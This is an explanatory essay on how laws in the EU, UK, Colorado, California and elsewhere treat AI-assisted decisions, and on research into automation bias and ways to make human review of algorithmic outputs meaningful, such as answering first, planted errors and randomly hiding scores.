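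The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment, credit and public benefits. A system in one of these areas is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing decisions. A system that only sorts documents might be exempt, but one that profiles people is always high-risk. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override the output and stay aware of what the Act calls "automation bias". A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

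Colorado's new law goes further than California's. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced a 2024 AI law that had never taken effect. It covers technology used to "make, guide, or assist" decisions about people in fields such as employment, housing and insurance, as long as the output "materially influences" the decision. To meet that test, the output must be more than a negligible factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring someone. The law still applies if a human signs off on the decision.

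If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the software's role in it. That person can ask for incorrect data to be corrected, but not the score itself. They can also ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs training, the authority to change the decision and enough information to understand the output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and may not default to what the system proposed.

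Showing that an output "affects the outcome" is difficult, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Colorado's draft rules from August 2026 would presume that a score had a material influence if the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. The company could rebut this presumption, but might have to keep evidence that a person had exercised independent judgement.

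Suppose an employer rejects 95 applicants with poor scores, including 80 whom it would have rejected anyway. The presumption would cover all 95. Without it, only the other 15 might have a claim, and none of them could prove that the score changed the outcome. The presumption covers too many people so that those 15 don't have to prove it.

Business groups objected. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) called Colorado's threshold "significantly lower" than California's and warned that unclear rules could disrupt routine business. The US Chamber of Commerce asked the state to narrow the presumption and publish an estimate of what the rules would cost (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

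Colorado adopted final rules on 19 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A company that refuses a human review as commercially unreasonable must support that claim with specific evidence. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state may not be able to enforce it then because the AI company xAI has sued. xAI had 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file a motion. Under a court order, the attorney general must wait until 14 days after the court rules on that motion to enforce the law, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

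### A refusal in 40 seconds

Suppose a screening company rates a job applicant 18 out of 20 for the risk that he will quit within a year, and recommends that the employer reject him. A manager with full authority to hire him sees the score and approves the rejection 40 seconds later. To apply Arizona's law, suppose instead that a medical director denies a claim this way. To apply *Loomis*, suppose that a judge refuses probation this way.

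| Law | What it depends on | The 40-second refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after SCHUFA | Whether the employer draws strongly on the score, or the manager's role is only apparent | Probably automated if the employer rejects almost everyone with such a score |
| UK Act of 2025 | Whether a person was meaningfully involved | Probably automated if she looked only at the score |
| California | Whether a person understood and analysed the output and other relevant information | Covered if she looked only at the score |
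| EU AI Act | What the system is for, and whether it profiles people | High-risk, however long she took |
| Colorado | Whether the score was more than a negligible factor and affected the outcome | Very likely covered |
| Arizona | Whether the medical director used independent medical judgement | Probably unlawful if he relied only on the score |
| *Loomis* | Whether the score determined the sentence | Allowed if the judge gives independent reasons that support the result |

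None of these laws sets a minimum review time. In 40 seconds, a manager can notice that an applicant lacks a required licence, and she may have read his application the day before. She could also leave the file open for 20 minutes without reading it. A 40-second review is a reason to investigate, but a regulator would also need to know which documents she opened and how she usually responds to such scores.

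The answer is least certain under the GDPR. The applicant can't show from his rejection alone that the employer draws strongly on the scores. He would need information about other people's cases, which he doesn't have. It is also unclear how far the SCHUFA ruling applies if the employer runs the scoring software itself. The court was partly concerned that the company making the decision couldn't explain the score, and an employer with its own software might be able to explain it. But if the manager's approval were a formality, the rejection itself could still count as an automated decision.

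In Britain and California, the dispute would probably be about what she did besides looking at the number. If she glanced at the applicant's CV, a lawyer could argue that she had analysed other relevant information, and the applicant could reply that nobody analyses a CV in half a minute. The *Loomis* test is the easiest to satisfy on paper, because a judge swayed by a score of 18 can cite the seriousness of the crime, and an appeal court can't see how much each consideration influenced her.

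### Queues and summaries

Even the broader laws don't cover some of the ways software steers decisions. Colorado's law excludes tools that a person uses "solely" to summarise, organise or route information for human review. If a private care company used the software from the home-care example, its risk score would probably be covered, but the half-page summary that left out the man's fall might not be. A lawyer could argue that choosing six facts out of 40 is itself an inference about what matters, but the exclusion seems to have been written for exactly this kind of tool.

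Colorado's law probably would not cover the city in the original example. The law lists public benefits among its subjects, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law says it doesn't apply to state and local governments. The law also excludes activities related to fraud prevention, so it might not cover a system that selects suspicious claims even if a private company runs it.

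The reasoning in SCHUFA might apply to some review queues. Under the Dutch benefits model, a new claimant whom the software selected for review had to wait for her money until the reviewer had finished. A lawyer could argue that the selection significantly affected her before any official decided her claim. That would extend the ruling, which concerned credit scores, not the order in which an agency reviews files. EU countries can also pass laws that authorise automated decisions to detect fraud and tax evasion, if those laws include safeguards.

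### Is there a real line between human and automated decisions?

Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that many risks of discrimination are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automated. One reason is that officials may rubber-stamp the computer's recommendations. A law that applies only to fully automated decisions can therefore exclude people who face much the same risk.

The experiments on advice also suggest that someone can be fully involved in a decision and still be strongly influenced. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells would pass any sensible test of human involvement, because they examined every image, yet the AI's figures still shifted their estimates. And when an official signs without looking, the result may be the same as a careful review would have produced. What a person did is therefore a poor measure of how much the software mattered.

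The split can also produce arbitrary results. Suppose one Californian employer automatically rejects every applicant with a score above 15, while another has a trained manager who considers each file and accepts 98 of every 100 proposed rejections. Only applicants to the first employer have rights under the rules on automated decisions, though both groups have almost the same chance of rejection. A company that wants to avoid the rules has an incentive to employ the least demanding reviewer who still meets the test.

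The usual reply is that a law covering every kind of influence would apply to almost every official decision. Caseworkers sort files in spreadsheets, look up addresses on maps and read search results that software has ranked. Colorado's phrase "make, guide, or assist" was so broad that legislators had to exclude 14 types of technology by name, including calculators and spell-checkers. If an agency made 10,000 decisions a year and everyone could demand a 20-minute review, those reviews could take more than 3,300 hours. Staff would have less time for the cases in which software had effectively decided the outcome.

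This is a good argument against giving everyone the same full set of rights, but it is less convincing against a law whose duties grow with the software's influence or the harm at stake, because telling someone that a score played a part takes far less work than reviewing the case again. Colorado's law works partly this way. It requires only a general public notice before the decision, an individual explanation if the result is unfavourable, and human review on request. The EU's AI Act also includes a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions, even if they were not solely automated.

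Another reason to keep a separate rule for decisions that nobody reviews is that an applicant may have an explanation that isn't in the data, such as that he left his last two jobs to care for his dying father. A manager can take that into account even if the score has influenced her, but a program that accepts only employment dates can't. Research on automation bias doesn't refute this argument, but it does undermine the assumption that people who have dealt with a manager have less need to know the software's output.

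## What makes human review more than a signature?

Colorado's law calls for a trained reviewer with the authority to change a decision, and California's rules call for one who can interpret the software's output. Both rely on the reviewer to catch the software's mistakes, but Ben Green, who ran the loan and bail experiment with Yiling Chen, doubts that reviewers will. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes on its own, 14 rely on officials' discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement.

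Green argues that most research contradicts the assumption behind all three approaches. People tend to follow wrong advice, reject right advice, and make decisions worse when they override the software. Agencies usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, so they are asking staff to check work that the software does better. Explanations of the software's output, which several of the documents recommend, have sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

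Green also argues that the promise of human review makes a faulty tool easier to adopt and shifts the blame for the tool's mistakes. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed sloppy investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had been careless, but Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to use the system.

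### Do reviewers correct a biased tool?

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the generic AI's group that relying on the grades might lead them to discriminate.

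The professionals followed the biased AI as often as the fair one. Those working without AI favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the biased AI. The fair AI did not remove the bias based on nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals as averse to algorithms because they often chose the applicant with the lower grade, even though following either AI would have earned most of them more money. The biased grades still changed whom they chose, so frequent overrides did not protect applicants from the AI's bias. In interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

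Another experiment supports Green's claim that oversight makes tools easier to accept. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students, to predict American pupils' results in a maths test. For each block of five pupils, participants chose between estimates from a statistical model and estimates from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Those who had to submit the estimate unchanged chose the model 66% of the time. Those who could adjust it chose the model more often, by 7 percentage points.

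The adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Participants also corrected badly wrong estimates less often, and by smaller amounts, than slightly wrong ones. Yet those who could adjust the estimates were more confident in their answers.

In both experiments, people saw the same facts about each person that the software used, so they had little chance to correct it with something only they knew. Colorado's social workers had that chance because their tool had no data on the current allegation. The experiments are therefore good evidence that permission to override does not make people good at finding errors, but weaker evidence about officials who have met the applicant.

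### Making the institution justify the tool

Green wants to shift the burden from the reviewer to the agency. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a report explaining why the algorithm is appropriate and giving evidence that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the city council's approval.

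Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would be ruled out however accurate the software was. For the rest, the role of software would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision needs individual judgement:

| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy software | Mostly or only people | Only people |
| Trustworthy software | Mostly or only software | Mostly or only people |

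Where the table has "mostly or only people", software could assist only to the extent that research showed it improved people's decisions. The agency would test the software first on laypeople, then on its own staff in simulated cases, and would keep monitoring overrides after adopting it.

Others are less pessimistic about reviewers. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article, points out that people have successfully taken control of self-driving cars in dangerous situations. But it reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. Walter (2023) likewise proposes testing oversight and not relying on it where it fails. This proposal is close to Green's demand for evidence, but it doesn't require a public vote.

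Colorado's tool left out the allegation itself, yet children in the trial seem to have been safer when teams used it. This raises a more serious difficulty for Green's argument that if a tool leaves out something essential to a decision, the agency should add it or stop using the tool.

Simulations can also mislead an agency about what its staff will do at work, where they have more information and more to lose. And Green's process requires justification for new software but not for letting officials continue without it, even if they decide badly. Green replies that an agency can reject an algorithm and still make other reforms. That is true, but the agency may not make any.

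### Deciding before seeing the score

An official who records her own decision before seeing the software's proposal can compare the two. Many systems have no step for this. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. It shows the official its assessment first, with one button to confirm it and another to modify it.

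Agudo and colleagues simulated this process by asking 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of three defendants from witness statements, with help from an AI that was wrong about the third. Across this and a follow-up experiment, the wrong advice was most harmful when people saw it before giving their own judgement. The design guarantees some of that difference, because advice can't influence a judgement people have already recorded. Swaroop and colleagues' alien game provides better evidence, because they measured how often people's final answers followed poor advice.

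Researchers call a step like this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can agree. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Agudo and colleagues summarise, people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered first followed wrong advice less often, but some still followed it. A screen could force reflection in other ways, such as requiring caseworkers to enter the fact in the file that counts most against the proposal. The experiment's results may not apply to such prompts, and a caseworker who sees the same question forty times a day may stop thinking about it.

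Answering first also takes longer, and it achieves little if the official hasn't read the file, because a caseworker with two minutes per application will record a guess.

In *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* (2026), four language models acted as welfare reviewers and made 16,070 decisions. Seeing the software's recommendation first reduced the share of errors they corrected in routine cases by 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points. More accurate software also made them more dependent on it in unusual cases, but only when they saw its recommendation first. The paper states that these results are not estimates of human behaviour, but an agency could test whether its caseworkers respond in the same way.

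### Planted errors and second readers

Airport software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags to keep screeners alert and check whether they notice. A benefits office could similarly give reviewers fictional files in which the software's proposal is clearly wrong.

Dell'Acqua reports in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, as do Athey and colleagues, that a less accurate AI may work better because reviewers stay attentive. Planted errors might keep them attentive without making the real advice worse. The case for planting errors is strongest when the software is good. If a program is wrong once in 200 files, a caseworker who reviews 40 a day will see about one mistake a week. One planted error a day would raise that to about six a week.

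Planted files also measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, which an override rate can't do. If an office's staff catch 60 of 100 planted errors, they probably catch between 50% and 70% of errors of that kind. Two offices with the same 3% override rate could catch very different shares of planted errors.

Baggage screening is a visual search that takes seconds, so its results may not hold for reviewing sixty pages of notes. Staff might learn to recognise the fictional files, or become so suspicious that they reject good proposals. The office also has to pay for the time staff spend on these files and make sure that none of them leads to a real payment or visit.

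A second reader helps if she makes different mistakes from the first. If two caseworkers each miss 30% of the software's errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of the errors will get past both. But if both read the same summary, and it leaves out the man's fall in March, both will miss the fall. The second reader should therefore start from the original notes, without seeing the score or her colleague's decision. In the Colorado group discussions, by contrast, the first person to speak could influence everyone else.

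Reading every file twice doubles the reading work, and someone also has to settle the disagreements. An office could limit second readings to refusals that would be hard to reverse, plus a random sample of other cases.

### Would showing uncertainty help?

The caseworker in the home-care example sees a score of 34, below the threshold of 40 for daily help. If the screen also showed that the man's true risk probably lay between 25 and 45, she would know that he could be on either side of the threshold, and she might read the notes more closely.

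A large field experiment bears on this idea, though it didn't test it directly. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models that rated each applicant from 1 to 10. The models gave different ratings to 73% of applicants, and for about a fifth the ratings differed by three levels or more. Admissions officers saw only one model's rating, chosen at random, with no sign that the other model had given a different one.

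Where the models disagreed, showing the higher rating made an applicant 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions barely depended on which model they saw. This is encouraging evidence that experts can keep some of a model's arbitrariness out of their decisions. But the result is still compatible with an increase of just over one percentage point, and because only about 4% of these applicants got in, that would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

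The ratings were a rough guide for admissions officers, who also read essays and recommendation letters. No one was admitted or rejected automatically because of a rating, and the ratings didn't come with a suggested decision. Officials might respond more strongly to a score that comes with a threshold and a proposed action. The experiment also can't show how much the ratings influenced admissions overall, because every applicant had one.

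Disagreement between models could still help an agency choose which cases its reviewers should focus on. Flagging every disagreement would have covered almost three-quarters of these applicants, and officers would soon have ignored the flag. Flagging only gaps of three levels or more would have covered a more manageable fifth, although nobody has shown that the flag would improve officers' decisions in those cases.

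### Written reasons and minimum times

Asking for a written reason in every case, not just for overrides, takes a lot of staff time. Asking in a random tenth of cases would cut the time spent on reasons for 1,000 cases from about 167 hours to about 17. If the request came only after the official had decided, and was equally likely whatever she had decided, she would have no incentive to agree with the system just to avoid the form.

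The sample would also give supervisors some acceptances to examine alongside the overrides. But an official can invent a reason after the fact or have a language model write one, so a supervisor would have to check some of the reasons against the files. Green lists written justification for overrides among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. Asking for reasons equally for acceptances and overrides also needs evaluation.

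A minimum time per case would rule out three-second signatures, but it couldn't make anyone read the file. It might work better as a limit on how many files managers can give each reviewer. With a minimum of five minutes, one reviewer could sign at most 96 files in eight hours, so an office that receives 240 a day would have to use three reviewers or let the queue grow. A longer queue harms applicants who need help while they wait, such as someone who can't dress himself. A fixed minimum also makes reviewers spend time on simple files that they could spend on difficult ones. Requiring an average across the day would avoid that, but staff could meet it by lingering over a few files and rushing the rest.

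### Hiding the output at random

An organisation can measure how much its software influences decisions by hiding the output in a random share of cases. Wang and Baiocchi explain that the software still runs and records what it would have proposed, but the official doesn't see it. Dane County's bail trial worked this way. The organisation then compares decisions, time spent and outcomes between cases where officials saw the output and cases where they didn't.

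Suppose the city in the home-care example hides the score, the proposal and the summary for 400 of its next 2,000 applications. All the figures below are invented.

| | Output hidden | Output shown |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 400 | 1,600 |
| Decisions that match the program's proposal | 70% | 88% |
| Applicants who get daily visits | 30% | 30% |
| Average time per file | 22 minutes | 14 minutes |
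| Applicants admitted to hospital within six months | 9% | 8% |

Caseworkers would have agreed with the program 70% of the time without seeing its output. Seeing it raised agreement by 18 percentage points, give or take about five. The share of applicants who got daily visits didn't change, but the program changed which applicants got them.

The output also saved eight minutes per file. Whether that is a benefit depends on what caseworkers stopped reading, and the hospital samples are too small to show whether it is. The true effect could be anywhere from four fewer admissions per 100 applicants to two more. To reliably detect a difference of one percentage point, the city would need about 12,000 applications in each group. It can therefore measure the program's influence within months, but may need years to learn whether that influence is good for applicants.

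The city could run further comparisons to find out which part of the software matters. It could hide the proposal but leave the score, or replace the summary with the full notes and allow time to read them.

Hiding the output case by case can give misleading results if caseworkers are out of practice at working without it. Randomising caseworkers instead of cases, as Wang and Baiocchi propose, avoids this problem. But caseworkers differ in skill and strictness, so randomising 20 of them would give a much less precise answer than randomising 2,000 files separately. The method also depends on one caseworker's access not affecting another's decisions, which fails if colleagues discuss their cases.

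Such trials can be run in ordinary government offices. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) uses a randomised trial and argues that agencies need to evaluate AI in the setting where staff will use it.

### When is it wrong to hide a score?

Hiding an output is easiest to defend while informed people disagree about whether seeing it helps. Before the Colorado trial, nobody knew if the scores would protect children, so withholding them for half of households was a fair way to find out. Withholding them in that county now would be hard to justify for anyone who finds the results convincing, though people who think the question is still open could support another trial.

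Some outputs should never be hidden. If software detects that a patient has been prescribed a dangerous combination of drugs, the doctor needs to know, whichever group the patient is in. The city could make its program reveal any score above 90 and leave those applicants out of both groups when it compares results. The law may also require officials to consider a score, as it did in Kentucky, and an agency can't suspend that duty to run an experiment.

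People who apply for care or appear before a judge usually can't refuse to take part in a trial, since they have nowhere else to go. An independent ethics board should therefore approve the trial, and the agency should announce it and agree in advance when to stop. The stopping rule has to protect both the group with scores and the group without, because the output itself may cause harm. A Dutch parent in a trial of the benefits model would have been safer in the group without a score.

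Some designs are gentler. Lee and colleagues considered it unethical to show officers a score known to be worse, so they randomised between two models they had equal reason to trust. An agency that can't train all its staff at once can also draw lots for who starts first. Applicants whose caseworkers start last then wait no longer for the software than they would under any other timetable.
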